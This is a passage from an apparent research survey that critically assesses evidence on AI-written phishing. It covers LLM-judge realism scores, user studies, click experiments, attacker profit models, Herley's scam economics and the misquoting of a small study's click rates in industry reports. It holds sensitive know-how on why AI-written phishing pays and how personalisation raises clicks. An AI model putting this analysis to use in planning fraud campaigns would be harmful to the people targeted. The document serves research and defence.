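The judges in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also scored 2,000 genuine emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. These averaged 3.69 of the seven features in the table, compared with about 6.11 for the AI-written phishing. The percentages for reported phishing add up to an average of 3.05, so on this measure genuine office email is much closer to reported phishing than to AI-written phishing.

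Most office email isn't trying hard to persuade anyone, and the judges found emotional manipulation in only 7% of the Enron messages. A high total means that an email has many of the features the researchers expect in successful phishing. It doesn't show that a recipient would take the email for a real one, and a dull note with few of these features might be more convincing.

Several features are also easy to achieve. An email counts as having a credible sender if it includes details meant to make the sender seem credible, and as technically sophisticated if it has links or structured formatting. All five models scored about 100% for natural language, so that feature can't be used to distinguish between them or to measure improvement in a later model.

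### How well the judges agreed with people

To check the LLM judges, two people scored 150 of the AI-written emails on all eight features, producing 1,200 yes-or-no labels. The judges' majority vote matched the human consensus on 1,173 of them (97.75%). The two people agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three models agreed with each other less closely, with a kappa of 0.70.

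The judges' 97.75% accuracy overstates how well they spotted missing features, because nearly every answer was yes. If the checked emails resembled the rest, a judge that always answered yes would have matched the humans on about 90% of labels (a new calculation from the published scores). About 116 labels would have been no, and the judges wrongly answered yes to 14 of those, or about one in eight.

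Most of the disagreements were about the sender's credibility, which is probably one of the features that matter most to a real recipient. The check also covered only AI-written emails. The researchers had people verify which reported emails counted as spear phishing, but that doesn't show how accurately the judges scored those emails for persuasiveness or natural language.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the models could apply the scoring rules as people do. No one sent any of the generated emails, so the study couldn't test whether the features predict clicks. For the same reason, the "success rates" between 60% and 94.3% that the paper's cost table lists for the five models can't be the share of people deceived.

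### Strangers reading someone else's email

The user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* replaced the LLM judges with 70 people. Half saw three AI-written phishing emails, and the other half saw three reported phishing emails. Everyone also saw two genuine Enron emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, average suspicion was 2.75 for the AI-written phishing and 4.44 for the reported phishing.

The published test statistic converts to a large effect size, which suggests that the type of phishing people saw accounts for about 39% of the variation in their ranked suspicion scores. A difference this big is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 35 people in each group. But the comparison still depends on the weak baseline, and the researchers picked the 35 AI-written emails as representative examples, so some may be better than average.

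The participants who saw AI-written phishing rated the genuine emails 3.11 for suspicion on average, slightly higher than the fake ones. A cautious reading is that people are bad at judging email addressed to somebody else, rather than that AI phishing now passes for ordinary correspondence. An old Enron message may refer to colleagues and deals that mean nothing to an outsider, while a phishing email about a hobby needs no such background.

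For the same reason, participants could see that an email contained personal details but couldn't tell whether they were true. Among the AI-written emails, those that seemed more personalized also seemed less suspicious (a rank correlation of −0.49), but the intended recipient might have spotted a mistake immediately. The researchers acknowledge that the study measures a neutral reader's impressions, and cite ethical concerns about testing the emails on their targets.

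### What personal detail added for the intended recipient

Francia and colleagues had participants rate emails about their own jobs. Each person supplied the details, and GPT-4o wrote two emails at each of four levels of information.

| Information available to the model | Average convincingness | Chose to open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
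| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Francia and colleagues estimate that convincingness rose by 2.40 points per level (95% interval 1.29 to 3.51), treating the levels as evenly spaced. The highest level scored 7.61 points above the lowest. This difference is real but modest, about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was almost 30 points.

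The odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% per level (13% to 46%). For someone with a one-in-three chance of choosing the link, or odds of 1 to 2, that increase would raise the chance to 39%. The average increase across all participants was smaller, at just under four percentage points per level.

Much of the increase came at the last level and was concentrated in one type of email. In 300 of the 358 emails at that level, a named person mentioned the participant's coworker, and participants chose the link in 47.3% of them. Based on the published totals, they did so for only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, a lower rate than for the least personalized emails. GPT-4o chose the apparent sender of each email, so the two groups could differ in other ways, and 58 is a small number. Still, a steady increase of 2.40 points per level is a simplification. More information didn't help the model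 much unless the email used it in a particular way.

The participants' explanations fit this. Participants mentioned personal relevance in 61% of their explanations of what made an email convincing, but also in 31% of their explanations of what made one unconvincing, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. Of the 62 comments about the communication channel, 58 were negative, for example because a shared document would normally arrive through Microsoft Teams. An LLM judge that sees only the text would have no information about how the recipient's office shares documents.

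The raters knew that every email was phishing, so it isn't clear what they meant by "convincing". Some may have imagined finding the email in their inbox, while others may have judged how good a fake it was. The survey also made them choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting the email and reporting it. They couldn't choose to ignore it, as people easily can with a real email, and this could have raised the share who said they would open the link.

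These problems affect the comparison between levels less, because every participant received the same instructions and rated emails from all four levels. The survey is reasonably good evidence that these raters found this model's most detailed emails more convincing than its least detailed ones.

### Two judges, the same emails

AI developers also use LLM judges in their own tests, and the choice of judge can determine the result. To test phishing detection, Heiding and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious 381 emails were on a scale from 0 to 100. The emails included 51 AI-written ones from the click experiment.

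| Emails | Number | GPT-4o's mean score | Claude's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 18 | 22 | 15 |
| AI-written, sent to participants | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| For invented people, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 24 | 79 |
| For invented people, by o1-preview | 50 | 28 | 81 |
| For invented people, by GPT-4o | 50 | 34 | 83 |
| For invented people, by Llama 3.1 | 50 | 38 | 84 |
| For invented people, by GPT-3.5 | 50 | 50 | 84 |
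| Phishing from online databases | 53 | 63 | 76 |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 52 | 81 |

GPT-4o gave the 51 emails an average score of 32, only ten points above its score for genuine email. Claude gave the same emails an average of 83. With a threshold of 50 for calling an email phishing, GPT-4o caught 15% of them and Claude caught all of them. A researcher who used only one of these models might report that the emails were nearly indistinguishable from real ones or that they were obvious fakes, depending on the model.

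More than half of the people who received these emails clicked. Claude was much better than they were at detecting phishing, which made its scores a poor guide to how people would react. A judge standing in for a human recipient should be fooled by roughly the same emails as the recipient.

The judges' scores also differed on which kinds of email were most suspicious. GPT-4o gave its highest average to phishing from online databases, while Claude gave that category its lowest average of any phishing category. Across the eight phishing categories, the rank correlation between the two sets of averages is about zero (calculated from the scores above).

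The two judges agreed much more on a narrower comparison. In five of the categories, different models wrote emails for the same 50 invented people, using the same instructions. Both judges found Claude's emails the least suspicious, followed by those from o1-preview and GPT-4o, and found those from Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 the most suspicious (the scores Claude gave the last two were tied when rounded). The average scores Claude gave the five categories differ by only five points, so the agreement could be partly luck. But it makes sense that judges would agree more when the emails differ in fewer ways.

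The wording of the question can also change the result. In a smaller test with 20 emails, Heiding and colleagues first asked five models what each email was trying to achieve, and then how suspicious it was. The models detected more phishing when asked about suspicion, but Mistral's model then also flagged many genuine emails. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may disagree less, but a study that uses one should still show that the judge's scores resemble those of the people it replaces.

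### Researchers grading their own output

Heiding and colleagues also graded the AI-written emails. A 5 meant they wouldn't change anything, a 4 meant they would change a few words, and a 1 meant the email needed work to be both credible and relevant. They gave 71% of the emails a 5, compared with 25% of the AI-written emails from their 2023 study. None of the later emails scored below 3, whereas three-quarters of the earlier ones did.

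The models had certainly improved between the two studies, but the researchers' grading standards could easily have shifted too. They built the tool, knew which emails it had written, and report no independent grader. Every percentage for 2023 is a multiple of 25, which is what we would see if they had graded only four emails. The paper doesn't give the number graded, but an increase from one email in four would be very weak evidence of rapid progress.

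The grades may have depended on the task. In one arm of the click experiment, the researchers could edit the AI's emails before sending them, and they changed 48%. In the other, the AI worked alone, and the researchers noted afterwards what they would have changed. The 71% appears to cover both arms, since the published percentages fit a total of 51 emails. If so, the researchers changed 12 of the 25 emails they could edit but would have changed only about three of the 26 they couldn't. Since the emails came from the same tool and the arms were assigned at random, people seem to find more to correct when they can edit.

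In that small experiment, the corrections made no clear difference to the click rate. Most of them changed only a word or two. A grade based on how much an expert would edit may therefore reflect differences that recipients don't notice.

### Plausibility ratings from people who clicked

Czybik and colleagues collected both ratings and clicks, but their experiment does not directly test whether ratings predict clicks, because the ratings came from employees who had already clicked. Employees who clicked on a phishing link reached a page that explained the training and invited them to complete a survey, which included a question about how plausible the email had been, on a scale from 1 to 6.

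| Email | Average plausibility | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, human | 5.00 | 24.2% |
| Generic, LLM | 4.75 | 3.7% |
| Spear phishing, LLM | 4.09 | 10.0% |
| Generic, human | 2.50 | 4.1% |

On the face of it, plausibility predicts clicks poorly. The LLM's generic email seemed more plausible than its spear phishing but got far fewer clicks. It also seemed much more plausible than the old password-reset email, but the two got about the same click rate.

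The survey can't support a conclusion that strong. Only 19 people completed it, and 11 of them had received LLM spear phishing. One of the paper's two tables of responses lists four people for human-written spear phishing and two for the LLM's generic email, but the other reverses these numbers. If the plausibility scores were also swapped, the LLM's generic email would score 5.00 instead of 4.75, still higher than the LLM's spear phishing.

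A larger survey of the same kind would have a worse problem, because everyone who answered had clicked. Suppose one email seems plausible to 40 of every 100 recipients and another to only four, and only those people click. They could give both emails a 5, even though the first had ten times the click rate. To learn how plausible an email seemed to its recipients, the researchers would also have to ask those who deleted it.

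Even so, the answers suggest that people sometimes click on emails they don't believe. Two people rated the password-reset email, and the published average and standard deviation imply that one gave it a 4 and the other a 1, the lowest possible score. The person who gave it a 1 had clicked on an email they found very implausible. Recipients of the LLM's spear phishing tended to agree that they had suspected something was wrong (3.63 out of 5) and that they had clicked out of curiosity (4.00). They answered after learning that the email was a test, which may have made them remember more suspicion than they had felt. But if the answers are even roughly right, a realism score doesn't measure some of the reasons people click.

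### Laboratory scores and field clicks

A better test is to have other people rate emails that have already gone out to real recipients, then check whether the emails with more clicks also seem more convincing. In the full Phishing Email Suspicion Test, phishing emails that had worked better in the field also seemed less suspicious to raters in the laboratory, even though the raters knew they were supposed to look for suspicious emails.

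This is the most encouraging evidence that realism ratings predict clicks, but it only compares emails. Because the raters and the field recipients were different groups, it can't show that someone who rates phishing as suspicious in a laboratory will avoid clicking on it at work, when they are busy and nobody has told them to be careful.

The Phish Scale is a more structured score. NIST (2020) presents it as a way for organizations to interpret click rates in their phishing training, since a low rate may mean only that the email was easy to spot. Whoever runs the exercise counts the visible warning signs in the email and judges how well its story fits the recipients' work. An email with few warning signs and a close fit counts as difficult.

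In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) applied the scale in a study of 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm. The click rate rose with difficulty, from 7.0% to 15.0%. A trained person can therefore identify emails that get about twice as many clicks as others, at least within one company.

The same study reports an eta-squared of 0.007, so difficulty accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. This is compatible with a doubled click rate, because most people don't click on either kind of email and those who do have many reasons. If half the employees had received emails with a 7% click rate and half had received emails with a 15% rate, difficulty would have explained only 1.6% of the variation. The scale is useful for comparing emails but is almost no help in predicting whether a particular person will click.

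These two results may not carry over to AI-written phishing. The Phishing Email Suspicion Test and the Phish Scale both date from before modern chatbots, when many phishing emails were clumsy. A rating can predict clicks well across emails that range from crude to polished, but much less well when every email is polished. Language models remove spelling mistakes and awkward phrasing, which are among the warning signs people look for. Without these mistakes, most of the difference between emails would have to come from how well the story fits the recipient, which strangers and LLM judges are badly placed to assess.

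### What a score can support

Realism scores are most useful for ranking messages that differ in only one respect, such as the model that wrote them, when the raters, instructions and comparison messages are the same. Czybik and colleagues used ratings this way before their experiment. Ten volunteers scored sample emails without knowing which model had written each one, and the researchers used the scores to choose the model that would write the spear phishing emails. This was sensible, because sending emails from every candidate would have required many more recipients. But they sent only the chosen model's emails, so we don't know whether another model would have got more clicks.

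A ranking can't be turned into a success rate without information about the setting. Suppose three emails with scores of 50, 60 and 70 get click rates of 2%, 4% and 6% at a company that has just trained its staff. At another company, the same emails might get 10%, 15% and 20%. The scores rank the emails correctly at both companies, but a score of 60 corresponds to a 4% click rate at the first and 15% at the second. The field experiments show that the difference between settings can be at least this large.

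A realism score also cannot measure uplift by itself. Raters could score messages from a trial in which only some writers had the AI system, but the scores would show only whether AI improved the writing.

To measure how well realism ratings predict clicks on AI-written phishing, researchers would need to rate many AI-written and human-written emails and send each one to randomly chosen recipients. With only six emails, as in the university experiment by Bethany and colleagues, a correlation of 0.8 between ratings and click rates would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, however many thousands of people received them. Researchers should also compare clicks on AI-written and human-written emails that have the same rating. If the AI-written emails got fewer clicks, their ratings would exaggerate the threat.

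## Cost models of what a click is worth to an attacker

Click rates and realism scores don't measure what a message costs to produce or what a click earns. An attacker phishing for money might accept a lower click rate if the messages were cheap enough, and might abandon a very convincing message that took too long to write. In their 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues model this trade-off using the click rates from their experiment with 101 volunteers.

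### The profit model

The expected profit from one message is:

profit per message = m × p × q − (w × t + C)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| m | Payoff from one successful attack | $136 |
| p | Probability that the recipient clicks | AI 53.8%, experts 54.2%, control 11.5% |
| q | Conversion rate | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% |
| w | Hourly wage the attacker gives up | $34.55 (US average) or $2.25 (global average) |
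| t | Human time per message | AI 1 minute, experts 30, control 15 |
| C | Other costs per message | AI $0.05, others $0.01 |

The paper gives the cost as w × t − C, but its results follow only if C is added. The wage w counts as a cost because the attacker could have earned it in an ordinary job, so zero profit means phishing pays the same as that job.

At the middle conversion rate, a click is worth $136 × 2.35%, or about $3.20. An AI message brings in $1.72 on average. After five cents of other costs and a minute of work at the low wage, $1.63 is left, or about $98 an hour at sixty messages an hour. An expert's message brings in $1.73 but takes half an hour of work, which costs $1.13. That leaves 60 cents a message, or about $1.20 an hour.

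| Profit per hour | Control | Expert | AI | AI with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wage, low conversion | −$34.20 | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$24.60 |
| US wage, middle | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
| US wage, high | −$29.60 | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $108.80 |
| Global wage, low conversion | −$1.90 | −$1.40 | $21.10 | $7.70 |
| Global wage, middle | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 | $39.70 |
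| Global wage, high | $2.70 | $9.40 | $341.90 | $141.10 |

AI alone earns more than AI with human corrections in every row, because the corrections take time and barely raise the click rate.

According to the paper's abstract, AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. In the table, the ratio of AI profit to expert profit is about 82 at the global wage and middle conversion rate, and about 36 at the high rate. In the other four rows the expert loses money, so the ratio is not meaningful. A ratio can be expected to vary this much when its denominator is close to zero.

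### Realism or saved time

The AI and expert messages had almost the same click rate, so more convincing text can't explain why AI is so much more profitable in the model. To see how much of that profit depends on realism, we can give the AI messages the control group's click rate and keep everything else the same. The first two rows below restate the published case at the global wage and middle conversion rate. The other two are new calculations with the same formula.

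| Case | Click rate | Minutes per message | Profit per hour | Profit per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 53.8% | 1 | $98 | $1.63 |
| Expert | 54.2% | 30 | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| AI with the control's clicks | 11.5% | 1 | $17 | $0.28 |
| AI with the expert's time | 53.8% | 30 | $1.10 | $0.55 |

An attacker using AI would still earn about 14 times as much per hour as the expert if the messages were no more convincing than recycled spam, but slightly less than the expert if the messages were convincing and took half an hour each. In this model, then, AI's advantage over the expert comes from saved time, though the better click rate of convincing messages does raise the profit from $17 to $98.

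The ranking is different in the last column, where AI with the control's clicks earns less than half as much per message as the expert. Profit per hour is the right measure for an attacker with millions of addresses and little time. But an attacker who wants to get into a particular company with 500 employees will run out of recipients before running out of time, so convincing text is worth much more to them.

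The hourly figure also depends heavily on the one minute allotted to each AI message. Elsewhere in the paper, Heiding and colleagues write that full automation removes all manual time. At half a minute per message, the profit would double to about $198 an hour. It would grow without limit as the time approached zero, so profit per hour of human work isn't a very informative measure of a process that needs almost no human work.

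### How long a human takes

The expert's thirty minutes are close to the time two of the researchers needed when they did the AI's work by hand for four people, which was about 23 minutes of research and 10 of writing per person. But the experts in the click experiment wrote one email for everyone in their group, so the model combines the click rate of a shared email with the cost of producing individual ones.

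If the thirty minutes were spread over the 24 recipients, each message would take 75 seconds and the expert would earn about $80 an hour, not far below the AI's rate. The shared email would probably do worse with a more varied audience, but an expert who spent half an hour on each person might get more than 54% to click. The control has a similar problem, because the model assigns fifteen minutes per recipient to a generic email that an attacker could send to thousands of people at once.

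The experiment at TU Braunschweig allows a better comparison, since both the expert and the models wrote a separate email for each person. The expert had five minutes for research and two for writing, while the models took about 45 seconds of computing time per email. Czybik and colleagues put the cost at about $0.03 per email, based on $20 for web searches and about $100 for a rented graphics processor to prepare 4,010 emails. Their introduction instead gives $150 for 3,310 people, or $0.045 each. Both figures are far below the $3.20 that a click is worth in the cost model.

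The 45 seconds are computer time, while the seven minutes are an expert's labor. An attacker can sleep while the computer runs, or rent ten computers. The expert's seven minutes cost 26 cents at the global wage and about $4 at the US wage.

We can apply Heiding and colleagues' formula to these results, using the global wage, the middle conversion rate, one cent for sending, and the same one minute of human time per AI message. At a click rate of 10.4% of delivered emails, an attacker using the models would earn about $15 an hour. The expert, at 24.2%, would earn about $4.30 an hour, but more per message, about 50 cents compared with 25 cents. AI's hourly advantage falls from more than 80 times to between three and four times.

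### Building the system

These figures exclude the cost of creating the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, or five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, the average wage they give for a machine learning engineer, that comes to $16,120. An attacker at the global wage would recover this after targeting 2,832 people at the high conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle rate or 45,860 at the low rate.

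The paper adds that for a group of around 5,000 people, AI is more profitable than human expertise at any of the three conversion rates. This contradicts its break-even figures. At the middle rate, the AI system would still be at a loss at 5,000 people, while the expert would have made a small profit. Based on the published inputs, AI overtakes the expert at roughly 15,500 people, whichever conversion rate applies. The conversion rate hardly matters because the two have nearly equal click rates, so AI has to recover its building cost from the time it saves, worth about a dollar per message.

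The wages are also inconsistent, since the attacker gives up $2.25 an hour to send messages but pays $62 an hour for development. Someone who could build the system at the lower wage would spend only $585 and break even after targeting about 360 people at the middle conversion rate. But with the click rate and message costs from TU Braunschweig, an attacker would have to target about 63,000 people to recover the original $16,120 development cost.

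Heiding and colleagues note that reusing open-source tools could reduce the development cost, and today's coding agents would probably reduce it too. This cost is the part of the model most relevant to publication, because a working generator that anyone could download would save an attacker much of the 260 hours but would barely lower the cost of each message, which is already a few cents.

### A conversion rate borrowed from marketing

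The conversion rate is the least certain input. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing. These range from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and beverages, with a median of 2.35% across industries. They caution that the rate for phishing could be higher if people who fall for the email are easy to deceive again, or lower if some notice the fraud after clicking.

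At the global wage, moving from the lowest rate to the highest raises AI's profit from $21 to $342 an hour. The small sample matters less, since the 95% interval for the AI's click rate, 35% to 71%, corresponds to profits between about $62 and $131 an hour. A much larger experiment would therefore do little to settle how profitable AI phishing is unless it measured more than clicks and its participants resembled the tens of thousands of strangers an attacker might target.

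Oest and colleagues measured a rate of 7.42% in real, older phishing campaigns. That is close to the model's high rate, and would put the profit from AI phishing at about $320 an hour. But they counted fraudulent transactions, and the attacker doesn't always keep the money, because a bank may reverse the payment.

The $136 payoff is an average of industry estimates. Heiding and colleagues suggest real payoffs could range from $10 for a low-value password to more than $10,000 for targeted corporate fraud. The model assumes the payoff doesn't depend on how easily a person is deceived. If the people who click most readily have less money to steal, a higher click rate would bring in less than the model predicts. The model doesn't cover attackers who want secrets or disruption instead of money.

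### Between the click and the loss

A click usually only opens a page. For the attacker to profit, the recipient then has to enter a password, the password has to be enough to get into the account, and the attacker has to move money out before the bank or the victim reacts. Phishing simulations can measure the first of these steps by recording who fills in a fake login form.

Fortra, which sells security training, counted more than 750,000 people who clicked and more than 250,000 who gave a password in its *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025). Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) reports the same data as 5.42% and 1.99% of 14 million recipients, so about 37% of clicks led to a password. In simulations by NCC Group, a security consultancy, about half of clicks led to a password, with a third in health and almost all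 in transport. Bethany and colleagues' 44% is in the same range.

If between a third and a half of people who click disclose a password, and about 7% of them lose money, most disclosures don't end in a recorded theft. This inference is rough because the figures come from different populations, but it suggests that even a count of stolen passwords would greatly overstate an attacker's successes.

Training companies have also begun to argue against relying on clicks. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reported on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks from Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations. The analysis favors measuring credential leaks and reporting as well. According to Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, the full count of 2,473,158 simulations covers all 1,288 organizations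 on its platform, but the findings rest on the 648 organizations with a complete 12-month record, which had 123,692 users.

The comparison over time uses even fewer messages, 354,962 simulations in total, and the groups at three, six, nine and twelve months overlapped but were not identical (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*). Clicks and leaks peaked at six months, when people received the most simulations, about half of them rated hard. Between six and twelve months, clicks fell by 27%, leaks by 41% and reports by 19%.

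Leaks fell faster than clicks, so leaks per click dropped by about 19% (a new calculation). Each click in the later group would have been worth about a fifth less to an attacker. The profit model can't account for this because it applies the same conversion rate to every arm and setting. The change in groups could explain some of the drop, and Pistachio has a commercial interest in showing that long training programs work. Pistachio's argument for counting leaks is still sound, because a click alone doesn't let an attacker log in.

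By the twelfth month, people reported suspicious messages 1.8 times as often as they clicked on them. One report can lower the value of a whole campaign, because it can lead security staff to remove similar messages from other inboxes. The model leaves out this effect because it treats each message separately. A low reporting rate doesn't always come with a high rate of password disclosure. In Fortra's data, the Middle East had the lowest rates of both among six regions.

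### Work after the click, and defenders who respond

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high. The omission especially inflates AI's profit, because a system that sends sixty messages an hour produces victims so quickly that dealing with them soon takes up much of the attacker's day. If each successful theft took an hour of human work, then at the global wage and middle conversion rate, AI's profit would fall from $98 to about $55 an hour, and the expert's from $1.20 to $1.10.

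The model also assumes that defenses don't improve as AI phishing spreads. Heiding and colleagues write that the large profits may last only until people adapt. Because the messages are so cheap, a filter alone would have to stop about 95% of additional AI messages before the average one lost money, based on the published inputs at the global wage and middle conversion rate. In Heiding and colleagues' detection test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met that standard and GPT-4o fell far short.

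The paper estimates that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs between $3.36 and $8.94, depending on which of three models is used. At the low conversion rate, screening is worthwhile if phishing makes up at least 0.69% to 2.56% of email, again depending on the model. The actual share is roughly 1%, so only the cheapest model would pay for itself. At the high conversion rate, where phishing is more lucrative, all three would.

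### Why an implausible message can pay

In the models so far, a click that leads nowhere costs the attacker nothing. In many frauds it does cost something, because someone has to answer each person who responds. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this cost to explain why emails promising a share of an African fortune are so obviously dubious.

Sending the first email is almost free. The expensive part is the correspondence that follows, often over many messages, with people who may back out before paying. Herley calls the people who would eventually pay "viable" and shows that pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

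d > C / (G + C)

Here d is the share of people who are viable, G is the net gain from each of them, and C is now the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. If one person in a hundred is viable, G has to be more than 99 times C.

When pursuing everyone is unprofitable, the fraudster has to tell good prospects from bad ones and be more selective as victims get rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack gains nine times what an unsuccessful one costs. When the viable share of the population falls from 10% to 1%, the most profitable number of victims falls by a factor of almost 24, because pursuing doubtful cases is no longer profitable.

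An absurd story screens potential victims at no cost to the scammer, because most people delete it and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley, quoted in Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012), predicts that a less outlandish email would attract more replies, including more from viable victims, but make less profit.

Here is an invented example, in which a fraudster sends two versions of a story to equally large groups.

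| | Polished story | Implausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay $500 | 20 | 15 |
| Income | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Profit if each reply costs $10 to handle | $0 | $6,500 |
| Profit if each reply costs $0.10 to handle | $9,900 | $7,490 |

The polished story gets ten times as many replies and would presumably get the higher realism score, but it is the worse choice for the attacker unless handling a reply costs less than about $2.78.

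Herley's evidence about real scammers is weaker than his mathematics. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that these figures show which emails scammers send, not which ones succeed. Perhaps beginners with few resources copy a familiar format and mostly fail, while a small number of scammers with better stories make most of the money. That would undermine Herley's explanation of Nigerian emails, but the effort spent on unproductive replies would still limit any fraud that requires conversation.

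The argument applies much less to ordinary password phishing, where a fake login page handles every visitor automatically. An extra click from someone who then leaves costs the attacker almost nothing, so a more convincing message is usually better. Herley treats spam similarly, since a failed attempt costs close to nothing and the sender has little reason to limit the number of targets.

### When AI answers the replies

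AI could move conversational fraud toward that zero-cost case. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022), a study of automated replies that waste scammers' time, warned before ChatGPT appeared that scammers could use similar text generators to handle parts of their conversations with victims. They could also use the generators to reply to human volunteers who try to waste their time, so that the volunteers waste their own time on a machine.

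Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that one scammer would be able to run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel. The version on Schneier's website, *LLMs and Phishing*, addresses Herley's argument. It holds that human-run scams are limited by the labor of persuading people to pay, not by the number of people who reply, and that language models will remove this limit. The essay adds that a subtler scammer has many more potential victims than one who relies on an absurd story.

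This is consistent with Herley's formula. As C approaches zero, almost any share of viable victims is enough to make an attack profitable, and attackers no longer have a reason to drive doubtful people away. Work done after a victim agrees to pay, such as moving stolen money, doesn't restore that reason, because it lowers the gain from people who pay without adding to the cost of those who don't. Filtering keeps some of its value if a person still has to step in earlier, for instance to win the victim's trust by phone.

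Phone calls may also become automated. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* that synthetic voices and language models reduce the need for human operators, a need that has traditionally limited phone scams.

It is harder to establish how far real scammers have automated their conversations. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams, cites earlier work on the continuing role of human labor and describes a mixture of people and language models as plausible. The study couldn't distinguish human-written messages from AI-written ones, so it couldn't measure the mixture. Herley's conclusion may reverse even without full automation. In the invented example, the polished story becomes the better choice once AI handles enough of the conversation to cut the cost of a reply from $10 to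 below $2.78.

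## AI-written phishing in real attacks

Experiments and cost models estimate what attackers could gain from AI. Security companies, email providers and the police see some of what attackers actually do, and their figures could in principle test those estimates. Readers can easily confuse how much phishing AI writes with whether AI-written phishing works better or costs victims more money. If criminals used AI to write every phishing email and people clicked as often as before, AI would have no effect on clicks despite writing 100% of phishing.

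### How 26 volunteers became a global statistic

In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI-automated phishing emails had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for "standard attempts", and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

These figures match the click rates for AI alone and for the control email in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, which had 26 volunteers in each of those two groups. Microsoft cites the study's 2024 preprint for the profit figure. It cites nothing for the click rates, but they almost certainly come from the same preprint. Microsoft's "4.5x increase" also fits, because it is the ratio of the two rounded percentages, although the unrounded rates give 4.7.

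Readers had good reason to mistake the click rates in Microsoft's report for the company's own data, because the report covers July 2024 to June 2025 unless it states otherwise and opens with the 5 billion emails Microsoft screens each day. The passage on phishing also doesn't mention that the human experts' email had the same 54% click rate as the AI-written one, or that the "standard attempts" were recycled spam.

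Microsoft's later descriptions moved further from the study. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, the blog post that launched the report, mentioned more efficient phishing but not the 54%. A month later, *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) said that AI-enhanced campaigns "now achieve" that rate. A Microsoft summary puts the 54%, which comes from 26 people, beside a statistic about 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts.

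Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) presents the result as an observation of real criminal attacks. It introduces the click rates with the words "we are seeing" and describes them as what happens when attackers build AI into phishing operations. It calls the difference a "450% increase", but a rise from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%.

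News coverage added further errors. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares AI phishing with "human ones" in its headline, and explains that most of the report's data came from Microsoft's 2025 fiscal year. In its post *Microsoft*, the email security vendor Paubox says the report measured 54% for AI-generated messages and 12% for manually written ones. Both comparisons are wrong, given the experts' result. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* took the figures from another news site, The Register, and named Microsoft's report as their origin.

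Chen and colleagues have since cited the statistic in the introduction to their survey, among industry reports, as the click rate that "AI-enabled phishing operations" achieved. The figure in the original experiment, Microsoft's report and this survey comes from the same few volunteers, so the three sources provide only one piece of evidence for it.

None of these retellings adds a measurement from real attacks. Microsoft might be able to produce one, since it screens both emails and links for many customers, but it would first have to identify which emails AI had written.

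### How much phishing AI writes

People who see a phishing email usually can't see how the attacker wrote it. An email provider has the message but not the request that produced it. An AI developer may have the request without knowing whether anyone sent the result, and if the criminal runs an open model on their own computer, the developer doesn't have the request either. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* mentions a Google report that hackers had tried to use its Gemini model to support their attacks. Such a report is good evidence that attackers want AI's help, but it can't show how much phishing is written with AI.

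According to Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026), the Japanese edition of the security company's report on AI, it is still difficult to prove that an attacker used AI, and in many incidents the data that security products collect don't show whether they did. Sophos could prove AI use in one case, which it calls unusual, because its investigators could examine a device that still held the attacker's development tools.

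Estimates of AI's share therefore rely mostly on the text. A detector is a program that has learned from examples to tell human writing from AI writing. It gives each email a score, and researchers count the emails above some threshold. The result includes some human-written emails and misses some AI-written ones, so the share the detector flags isn't the share that AI wrote. With known error rates, we can correct it:

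true share = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Here f is the share of human-written emails that the detector wrongly flags, and d is the share of AI-written emails that it catches. The table shows the correction for a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of AI-written emails.

| Share flagged | True share if f is 5% | True share if f is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 60% | 57% |

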